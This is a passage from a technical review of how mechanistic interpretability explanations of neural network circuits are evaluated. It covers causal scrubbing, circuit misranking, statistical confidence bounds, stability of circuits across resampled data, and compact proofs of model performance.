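A researcher can look for the inputs on which a circuit does worst instead of averaging over all of them. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the IOI circuit, the Python documentation circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. For each task, the paper paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all one million pairs and measured the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full network's.

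| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2's top answer was "Tiffany" by a wide margin. The circuit's top answers were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt. On the documentation task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it.

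The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the full network in all ten of its worst cases. These cases were also easy to explain, because they tended to combine a late year such as 1694, which allows very few answers, with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that romantic contexts activate parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit. The ten worst cases are only moderate evidence for this. Six involved a kiss or a necklace, but the other four all involved a basketball. In all ten, the right answer was a woman's name and the corrupted prompt seemed to be about men, so information about gender is another possible explanation.

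In two of the ten worst IOI cases, the circuit's top answer was still the right name, but the published KL divergences are puzzlingly large, at 13.50 and 13.35. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's top answer must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. If the full network is nearly certain of that same answer, the KL divergence for the next token can't be much more than 11. The published values may combine divergences from several token positions, or the calculation may contain an error. They are therefore better evidence about which prompts the circuit handles poorly than about how wrong its final answer is.

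The test was also harsher than the original ones, because the corrupted IOI prompt could have a different place and object as well as different names. The researchers defend this by arguing that the proposed mechanism doesn't use the place or the object. Mismatched places and objects also don't fully explain the failures. When the researchers went back to matched prompts, the average divergence fell, but the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the worst matched cases, the circuit confidently predicted the subject's name or a name from the corrupted prompt.

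A maximum is hard to estimate from a sample, since the next prompt could always be worse. High percentiles are easier to estimate. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that, with 1,282 independent samples, the 96th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile. Such a figure supports a claim about nearly all inputs from the chosen distribution, but not about inputs outside it. It also gives less detail than an average about how an explanation falls short in ordinary cases.

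### Judging explanations by their use

A few months after the causal scrubbing results came out, Buck Shlegeris said his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. Scores of around 95% would have made him sympathetic to the view that the explanations were basically correct. The actual scores were low enough that he considered the explanations only partly correct, and he didn't know how useful a partly correct explanation would be. He thought it plausible that these explanations were good enough for making AI systems safe, but also that they were too incomplete to be of any use.

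Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail or telling when it is using one mechanism instead of another. Researchers could still use causal scrubbing scores to guide their search for explanations, then check whether the explanations they find help with such tasks. He compared this to training language models to predict text but evaluating them largely on whether they can write plausible text.

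Testing whether explanations help researchers with a task would give a fidelity score a practical meaning. If explanations that score 90% reliably help researchers find failures and those that score 70% don't, the difference between the two scores matters. For the parenthesis checker, an obvious test is whether the explanation helps a researcher write strings that the network misclassifies. An explanation could pass that test and still be useless for another purpose, so the task would need to match the intended use.

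Success in one practical test is also weak evidence that an interpretability method will help with another. In a test Anthropic described in 2026, AI models had to predict whether a hypothetical change would alter another model's behaviour. Some saw only a transcript, while others could also make five queries about that model's activations using one of three interpretability tools. All three tools had helped in earlier exercises with specially trained models, but none improved on the predictions made from the transcript alone. The test did not evaluate fidelity scores.

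## How false or inferior explanations can score well

A fidelity score is useful only if better explanations score better. Researchers can check this when they already know the right explanation. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports such a check on a program that adds four digits. It adds the first two, then the third, then the fourth. The researchers ran causal scrubbing on 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which a program could add the digits.

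The true order had a squared error of zero, and shuffled labels had an error of 68.2. Reversing the first two digits correctly made no difference, since a + b equals b + a. The other orders did worse, and the more additions a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its error.

For example, one false hypothesis is that the program starts by adding the first and third digits. Those digits add up to 5 in both (3, 5, 2, 6) and (4, 9, 1, 0), so under this hypothesis, the first intermediate result can be swapped between the two inputs. But the program stores the sum of the first two digits, which is 8 for the first input and 13 for the second. After the swap, its output on the first input is 13 + 2 + 6 = 21 instead of 16.

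This is an easy case for the score, because the program never makes mistakes and so the cancellation described in the last section cannot occur. Each hypothesis also describes every step of the calculation.

### Explanations that the test cannot tell apart

A hypothesis can instead treat a whole stretch of computation as one node. If a researcher claims that part of a network sorts a list, causal scrubbing checks only that claim. The score would be the same whether that part used quicksort or mergesort, which reach the same result by different steps. A researcher who has quicksort in mind could easily take a perfect score as confirmation of it. To test for quicksort, the researcher has to divide the node into intermediate steps and make a claim about them. If the network uses mergesort, the swaps will then damage its performance.

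*Practical Pitfalls* gives an example in which a program answers a yes-or-no question about two digits from 1 to 9. The hypothesis used a different formula that gave the same answers for these digits, and its error was zero, compared with 0.49 for random labels. One reader noticed that the two formulas agree only when both numbers have the same sign. The test could not reveal this difference because the dataset contained only positive numbers. Anyone using the hypothesis to predict the program's answer for 3 and −2 could be wrong.

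Correlated features cause a similar problem. If two features always occur together in the dataset, labelling a component with either one allows exactly the same swaps. A strong correlation is almost as bad. Suppose a component detects feature A, which is present in half of the inputs, and a researcher mistakes it for a detector of feature B. If A and B agree on 98% of inputs, with the disagreements split evenly, swapping between inputs with the same value of B changes the value of A only 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4%, of the time, so the wrong label will lower the fidelity score very little. More samples from the same dataset won't help much, because the researcher needs inputs on which A and B differ.

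### Omitted inhibitors and leaked answers

An explanation can also score well by leaving out components that work against the behaviour. *Causal scrubbing* suggests why networks might have them. A network may use a rule of thumb that usually works, such as copying an earlier name, and have other components that suppress the rule when it would give the wrong answer. The Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit may be an example. On prompts where the rule works, these components only weaken the behaviour, so leaving them out can make up for something else the explanation lacks.

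The table gives invented contributions to the logit difference, which add up.

| | Prompts where the rule works | Prompts where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | +4 | −4 |
| Helper | +1 | 0 |
| Inhibitor | −1 | +5 |
| Whole network | 4 | 1 |
| Explanation with the rule alone | 4 | −4 |

A researcher who tests only the first kind of prompt will score the rule at 100% and have no reason to look for the helper or the inhibitor. On the second kind, the network gets the right answer only because of the inhibitor, and the explanation predicts the wrong answer. Circuit researchers usually choose prompts on which the network does well and a simple rule applies, so their datasets may contain few prompts of the second kind.

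The original work on causal scrubbing also includes a case in which a false hypothesis makes the scrubbed model much better than the original. The model has to guess one bit that it cannot calculate, and it can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know". Half of the questions are easy, and on these a right answer earns 2 and a wrong one −1. On the hard half, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one −20. "I don't know" always earns 0. The best strategy is to guess on easy questions and decline the hard ones, which earns 0.25 per question on average.

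The false hypothesis is that the model guesses on easy questions and knows the answer to hard ones. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces a hard question whose answer is 1 with any question for which the hypothesis gives 1. Half of the time the replacement is an easy question on which the model guesses 1, so the scrubbed model gets the hard question right. Its average reward is 2.625, more than ten times the original. The scrubbed model got this knowledge from the hypothesis, because the experimenter used the correct answers to choose the replacements. A result this far above the original would look suspicious, but a smaller leak of correct answers might go unnoticed, because it could offset a real error elsewhere and bring the score close to 100%.

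### Testing a prediction

In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing replied that the method is best seen as a way to work out a prediction from a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, making all the swaps it allows should not change the average output. A change means the hypothesis has a problem, but an unchanged average shows only that one prediction was correct, and "false hypotheses can make true predictions". The inventor regretted having presented the method as a test of hypotheses.

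This explains well why a low score is more informative than a high one. If a hypothesis is true, any selection of the allowed swaps should be harmless, so there is no special reason to choose them all at random. The inventor suggested looking for the selection that makes the hypothesis look worst.

One way to do this is to let an adversary make the hypothesis more specific by naming something the researcher left out, which swaps must then preserve too. In the rule-of-thumb example, the adversary would add the inhibitor. The explanation's logit difference would fall from 4 to 3 and its score from 100% to 75%, and the researcher would have to find the helper to bring the score back up.

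However, forbidding swaps does not expose every false hypothesis. The last section described a program that adds 2 to every sum, and a false hypothesis that the last number in each list, 1 or −1, doesn't matter. Within any group of inputs, random swaps turn 1 into −1 as often as they turn −1 into 1, so the average error stays at 2 whatever the adversary forbids. An adversary who could choose each replacement could always insert a 1, which raises the error to 4 on lists that end in −1. The average error then rises to 3, and the loss recovered falls to 75%. A commenter on the same discussion proposed this stronger version. The people who had constructed the counterexamples thought a worst-case test would catch them but give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

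The researcher and the adversary may also want to divide the network's computation in incompatible ways, and the inventors had no general method for combining their descriptions. They regard explanations of networks as open to revision, so a later argument can overturn even a good argument for one. On this view, a high score means that no one has yet found what the explanation leaves out.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

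Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of a given type. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

The researchers followed two common strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and then tried to interpret them by labelling their neurons with logic gates such as AND and OR. They accepted a set of labels only if the values of the labelled neurons always followed from one another as the gates require. Many circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and each one had several acceptable sets of labels.

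The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be built from simpler gates in more than one way. "A or B, but not both" combines an OR with an AND, while "A without B, or B without A" combines two different conditions. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network by measuring interchange intervention accuracy. Both scored 100%, each in several places in the network.

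The researchers found rival explanations even though each variable corresponded to a chosen subset of neurons, so these results do not depend on flexible maps like those in the section on interchange interventions.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about language models. First, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable, and many hypotheses can fit 16 true-or-false results. A task with more inputs would rule out more hypotheses, although a larger network also offers more candidates. Second, Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A network with two redundant copies of a mechanism would then have two incompatible explanations, even though each correctly describes one copy. The rival algorithms are a more serious problem because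 they imply different intermediate calculations in the network.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who wants only to predict or control a network, but understanding how the network reaches its answers requires stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence.

### Different circuits, possibly the same mechanism

Language models also have many high-scoring circuits for one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition,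 they searched for a circuit on three different sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes an edge if resampling it barely changes the output.

In all five models, circuits from the same word-frequency band had more edges in common than circuits from different bands, but the gap was small. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. This is weak evidence that the models use different circuits for common and rare words, because repeating the search within one band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band. Although their edges differed, circuits from repeated searches performed equally well on each other's test prompts.

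The researchers then tested the edges that seemed specific to one band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The edges that seemed specific to one band therefore helped the model copy words of any frequency. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

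*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to the models having redundant routes for the same computation. ACDC needs to keep only some of these routes, and small differences between prompts affect which ones it keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and using a memorised answer. In the six models that relied on different components for the two rules, the tests found differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

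The case for a single mechanism is good but incomplete. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger. That is plausible, but it means the smaller circuits lack something needed for rare words, so the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

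The researchers also copied the whole residual stream at the final token position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because activations copied at a late enough layer may already contain the answer, as with the name movers.

The same experiments show that a lenient test can greatly inflate an incomplete circuit's score. In the largest model, when the researchers kept only the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was about 12%. When they kept every outgoing edge of the components involved, it rose to about 97%. A reader who saw only the second figure might conclude that this small set of shared edges was nearly the whole mechanism.

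### When the worse circuit gets the better score

When several circuits are available, researchers need the score to pick out the best one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tested whether it does, using pairs of circuits of equal size. The researchers measured each circuit in two ways, on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first measure was a typical fidelity score, the KL divergence from the intact network. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact network, including when the network was wrong. This agreement was measured under resampling, with activations from three other prompts for each test prompt. For the greater-than task, the researchers replaced agreement with how often the circuit gave a valid later year.

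The researchers call it a misranking when the circuit with the better fidelity score does worse on the second measurement. They ran four search methods 30 times each on IOI, greater-than, Python documentation and acronym completion. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. The researchers compared only circuits found by the same method on the same task.

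| Search method | Misranked with resampling | With means | With zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The column headings refer to the replacement used for the fidelity score. The second measurement always used resampling.

The misranked circuits were usually almost as good as the ones they were compared with. With resampling, the median difference was 0.67 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300, which could easily depend on the choice of prompts. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings involved circuits that differed by 5 points or more, and those 36 were less than 1% of all the pairs. A researcher who followed the score under resampling would often pick the worse circuit, but it would seldom be much worse.

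The failures were worse in a second experiment, which did not involve search methods. The researchers replaced some components of published circuits with others, keeping the circuits the same size. On the greater-than task, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits when it used resampling and 53.4%, slightly worse than chance, when it used zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

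The researchers made the same kind of edits in ten small transformers whose mechanisms they already knew. In one, the true circuit agreed with the network on 99.9% of held-out answers. Yet with zero ablation, it scored worse on fidelity than 129 of 180 edited versions that agreed with the network less often. Those versions' agreement was 61 percentage points lower on average.

Other metrics also misrank circuits, and they often fail together. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the search methods, the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. All three metrics are computed from the same altered run, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the ranking is right.

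### Context distortion

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes these failures partly to what it calls context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the circuit works. This change disrupts some circuits less than others, and those circuits can score higher as a result.

For example, suppose a circuit calculates the right answer but needs an outside component to keep its signal at the right strength, which is nearly the same on every prompt. Replacing the component's output with its value from another prompt does little harm, but replacing it with zero stops the circuit from working. A cruder circuit that doesn't need the component would score higher under zero ablation, even though it reproduces the network's answers less well when the replacement values come from another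 prompt.

To test this idea, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the search methods. The two circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points, and the worse one scored better on both sets of prompts. The researchers then restored some of the intact network's signals, chosen at random, to the connections outside the circuits. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, restoring between 5% and 80% of the groups of connections. An attempt succeeded only if the same restoration reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts.

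They succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had originally used resampling. In 60 cases they succeeded after restoring about 5% of the groups, typically a single group of 17 connections. The circuits stayed the same, so the ranking depends on the signals that surround them. Resampling does not prevent this, because an activation that is natural on one prompt can still disrupt a circuit working on another.

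The 96% is less convincing evidence that the intact signals corrected a mistake. With 80% of the connections restored, both circuits receive much of what the intact network would give them, so their scores may be close and a small change could reverse the order. The researchers had many chances to find such a change. They did not try the same procedure on pairs that the score had ranked correctly, where it might have reversed many rankings too, and they did not compare intact signals with other replacements in the same places. The second set of prompts rules out restorations that worked only by luck on the first, but it doesn't make up for either missing test. The researchers acknowledge that restored signals can also carry information that the circuit could not compute itself.

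### Is held-out agreement a fair standard?

In these results, "worse" means worse on the second measurement, which is also a kind of fidelity score. The researchers measured agreement by running each circuit with resampled activations in the rest of the network, so context distortion affects this measurement too.

This matters most for the zero-ablation results. The circuit that needs a steady signal from an outside component passes with resampling but fails with zero ablation, because only zero ablation tests whether the circuit works without that component. A circuit that fails this test depends on something it leaves out. The 53.4% on the greater-than task is therefore strong evidence that zero ablation poorly predicts performance under resampling, but weaker evidence that the circuits it favours are worse explanations.

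This objection doesn't apply to the rates of 13.2% to 24.4%, because both measurements used resampling. But they still used different metrics, and KL divergence and agreement can rank circuits differently for good reasons. Suppose the intact network gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit with the percentages reversed has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but disagrees with the network's answer. Another circuit, with 90% for "Mary" and 10% for "John", agrees with the network's answer but has a divergence of 0.49. KL divergence favours the first circuit because it models the network's uncertainty much better, even though the second is a better guide to the network's choice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* recognises this difference and argues that the practical question is whether it leads researchers to choose circuits that lose a substantial amount of behaviour. The paper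 found that this rarely happened under resampling with circuits from real search methods.

Some evidence also supports the standard. The published IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99% of held-out answers. Replacing 5% of its edges reduced average agreement to 94.7%, and replacing 20% reduced it to 66.2%, so agreement falls as a plausible mechanism is damaged. The same was true of most of the small transformers with known mechanisms. In one of them, though, the true circuit had 97.3% agreement, and versions with three quarters of its edges replaced still averaged 90.2%.

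## Sampling error, search and selection

The small differences between most of the misranked circuits in the last section could depend on the choice of prompts. Every reported score has some of this uncertainty. It is an average over the prompts and interventions that the researcher happened to draw, while the claim usually concerns a much larger population. Asiaee writes the quantity that the researcher wants to know as

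θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input from a stated distribution, I is an intervention from another stated distribution, and Y is the score on one test, between 0 and 1. Fidelity and recovery both have this form.

### How many tests are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of n independent tests will miss θ by more than a margin ε:

P(|average − θ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If the researcher accepts a probability δ of missing, the required number of tests is

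n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so the researcher needs 738 tests. Halving the margin requires four times as many tests.

The tests have to be independent. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied how the number of times a symbol appears in a prompt affects a language model's preference between two answer words. In three of their four symbol orderings, the counts determine the entire prompt. Running such a prompt 96 times gives no more information about other prompts than running it once, so the paper gives no confidence intervals over prompts for those orderings.

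### Checking before the end

The 738 tests are enough only if the researcher fixes that number in advance. If the researcher instead checks after every 100 tests and stops as soon as the result looks good, each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky run. With an ordinary 5% significance test, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false positive to about 19%. Hoeffding's intervals are usually wider than they need to be, which gives some protection, but the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

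Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains θ. The researcher can then check at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% among all possible sample sizes, giving the nth interval an error probability of

δ(n) = 6δ / (π²n²)

These probabilities add up to δ, which makes the intervals wider. After 738 tests the margin is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,200 tests.

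A second version, the betting sequence, takes advantage of scores that vary little. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true mean is not some value m. Each test multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where the stake λ depends only on earlier results and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. If m is the true mean, the game is fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any m against which it does. For example, if every prompt has a recovery of 0.97 and m is 0.90, the capital grows by 3.5% per test at the maximum stake and passes 20 after 88 tests.

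Asiaee used both versions, with a limit of 2,000 tests, to certify that restoring sets of heads in the IOI circuit recovers at least a given share of the behaviour.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify 0.90: Hoeffding | Tests to certify 0.90: betting | Tests to certify 0.95: betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
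| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The higher threshold takes more tests because the averages are closer to it. Hoeffding's version did not certify 0.95 for any of these sets.

Narrower intervals also help with comparisons. In the MNIST experiment, Asiaee tested affine replacement and random pruning on the same images and swaps, so that differences in difficulty would largely cancel out. With half of the 256 units swapped, affine replacement led by 0.033. Hoeffding's margin of 0.067 is too wide to show which method is better, but the betting margin of 0.016 is narrow enough to favor affine replacement.

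### Looking for failures

A researcher who has found a few failures may want to run more tests like them. A plain average would then overstate the failure rate. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each score by the intervention's probability under the original distribution, divided by its probability under the new one.

Suppose 10% of interventions always fail and the rest never do. The researcher draws half the tests from the original distribution and half from the interventions that fail, so 55% of tests fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18, which returns the weighted average to 10%. Keeping some tests from the original distribution prevents extreme weights, and here no weight can exceed 2.

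Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with a sampler that learned from earlier failures and one with a fixed preference for influential units. Ordinary sampling had the lowest median number of tests on both tasks. To establish that a poor reduced network had a fidelity below 0.70, it took a median of 88 tests over five runs, compared with 118 for the sampler that learned from failures and 201 for the one with a fixed preference. To certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, the medians were 1,217, 3,800 and 1,708. Asiaee concludes that learning from failures is more useful for finding failures than for certifying a good score, and the sampler that did so beat ordinary sampling in three of the five runs on the first task. But the poor network failed nearly half of its tests, so ordinary sampling found failures immediately. Learning from failures should help more when they are rare, which this comparison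 did not test.

Asiaee states that the guarantees cover only the estimate, not whether the metric captures the mechanism. The 102 tests show that restoring 13 heads recovers at least 90% of the behaviour on prompts of this kind. Ten thousand more tests would not show whether those heads compute the answer or pass on what earlier heads computed.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A confidence interval describes how precise a score is, but the researcher still has to decide what score a good circuit should get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns several expectations about circuits into statistical tests, each with a null hypothesis that stands unless the data provide strong evidence against it.

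| Test | Null hypothesis | A good circuit should |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the network are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt | Leave it standing |
| Independence | Scores with the circuit ablated are unrelated to the intact network's scores | Leave it standing |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge usually matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit | Leave it standing for every edge |
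| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Overturn it |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Overturn it |

Shi and colleagues applied the first three tests to six known circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, one of them X-Proportion.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
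|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass in this table is weaker evidence than a fail, because with too few prompts the test can fail to reject the null hypothesis even for a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. It would fail a circuit that always falls short of the network by 0.01, but pass one that far overshoots on half the prompts and falls far short on the others.

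The minimality failures are easier to interpret because Shi and colleagues then found that they could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits from trained transformers also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. But damage was a poor measure of quality, because when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, ablating the entire network did less damage on the IOI and greater-than tasks than ablating the circuit alone. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros.

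### How good are random circuits?

A circuit's score means more if most circuits of the same size score badly. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports this comparison for a proposed circuit of six attention heads in a 16-head transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The circuit scored 0.953 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 of the 200 tested did at least as well as the circuit. If that rate held for all 8,008 possible sets, about 320 would do at least as well, and a researcher who tried sets at random would find one after about 25 attempts on average.

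Comparing selected components with a single random set can be misleading. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablating the selected heads in one model lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. Ablating ten random sets, matched for size and layer, lowered it by 21 points on average, but individual results ranged from a 73-point drop to a 1-point gain. With only one of these sets for comparison, the selected heads could have looked uniquely important or only about half as important as random ones. The paper attributes this spread to selections concentrated in the first layer.

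The paper also reports another comparison, in which the selected heads had 34 times the effect of random ones. That ratio is unreliable because the random sets averaged −0.5 points with a standard deviation of 5.1. Another ten random sets could easily have made it several times larger or smaller, or negative. The difference in percentage points would be more informative.

Researchers must also decide how closely to match the random sets to the selected one. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of 100 heads in a model that processes images and text. One selected set beat all 20 random sets matched for layer and attention to the image, but not all 20 matched for layer alone. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. The paper retested two of the selected sets that had beaten all 20 against 250 random sets, which lowers the smallest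 possible p-value to 0.4%.

### Correcting for the search

Random comparisons can still make a circuit that came from a long search look more faithful than it is. Suppose a researcher tests 100 circuits, each on its own 100 prompts, and every circuit's true rate of agreement with the network is 80%. The highest score will typically be about 90% by chance.

Asiaee suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. Under Hoeffding's formula, the number of tests required then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A margin of 0.05 requires 738 tests for one head and 1,732 for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Covering every possible set of those heads at once would require about 20,700. A simpler solution is to test the chosen circuit on fresh prompts. 738 of them are enough, provided the researcher doesn't return to the search after seeing the result.

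Li and colleagues reran their whole search on scrambled data to see what it would find if there were no effect to explain, which fresh prompts don't show. The search looks for heads responsible for the change in the model's preference when one symbol appears 150 times instead of 50. It ranks the model's 384 heads, narrows them to 48 in two stages, and then builds a set of up to 12. In each of 99 trials, they randomly swapped the "high count" and "low count" labels within pairs of prompts and ran every stage again.

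The real data scored 2.69, higher than any of the 99 scrambled trials. The p-value was therefore (0 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.01, the lowest that 99 trials can produce. Only the random ordering of symbols had enough distinct prompts for the test.

Li and colleagues caution that the result does not show that the selected heads are the only mechanism. The evidence about the heads is weaker than that caution suggests. The score can never exceed the size of the count effect in that trial, and scrambling the labels leaves almost no average effect, so any set of heads responsible for a substantial part of the real effect would probably have passed. Their comparison with random heads from the same layers is better evidence that the choice of heads matters. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts lowered accuracy on a reading task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

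### Circuits that change with the data

The search itself may return a different circuit when the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing prompts to repeat, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index:

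J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

The Jaccard index J averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges. Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In one version of Llama, two circuits for the greater-than task disagreed with the network on 20% and 19% of prompts, but shared only 8.6% of their combined edges.

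Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if J averages at least 0.8. This standard is demanding for small circuits, since two six-edge circuits that share five edges have a J of only 5/7, or 0.71. The Llama circuits for IOI had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts. Instability in circuits this poor is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable.

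The resampled circuits disagreed with the network on 44% of prompts on average, compared with 15% for circuits from paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues take this as evidence that circuits generalise badly to small changes in the data. But the paraphrasing average leaves out subject-verb agreement, where the Llama circuits were wrong about three quarters of the time. Much of the gap may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

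They also found that an edge's exact effect varies widely between prompts in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. The average can still be reliable, since its standard error over 100 independent prompts would be only 5% of the mean. The larger problem is probably the cut-off, because a small change in an edge's average can determine whether the edge is included. Gradient-based estimates add more noise, with standard deviations that often exceed the mean.

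Better estimates can reduce some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method that finds more consistent circuits on resampled data. It attributes the changes after rephrasing to the network, which tends to use different circuits for different templates. Other variation may be harmless, as when *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds different copying circuits that are equally good. Low overlap is therefore a reason to doubt that a particular list of edges is the mechanism, but it doesn't make the circuit's fidelity score wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

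### Proof instead of sampling

Unlike sampling, a proof leaves no chance of error, and an explanation of the model can make the proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by checking them all, without any understanding of the model.

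Their explanation is that the model's single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues used the model's structure to prove that it handles a sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler sequences correctly. For example, (5, 9, 2, 7) is covered by sequences such as (5, 9, 5, 7) and (2, 9, 2, 7), which have the same largest and last numbers but only one other value. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and in effect replace whatever it leaves out with the most damaging values possible, which they call "pessimal ablation".

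| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use the full explanation without one algebraic trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

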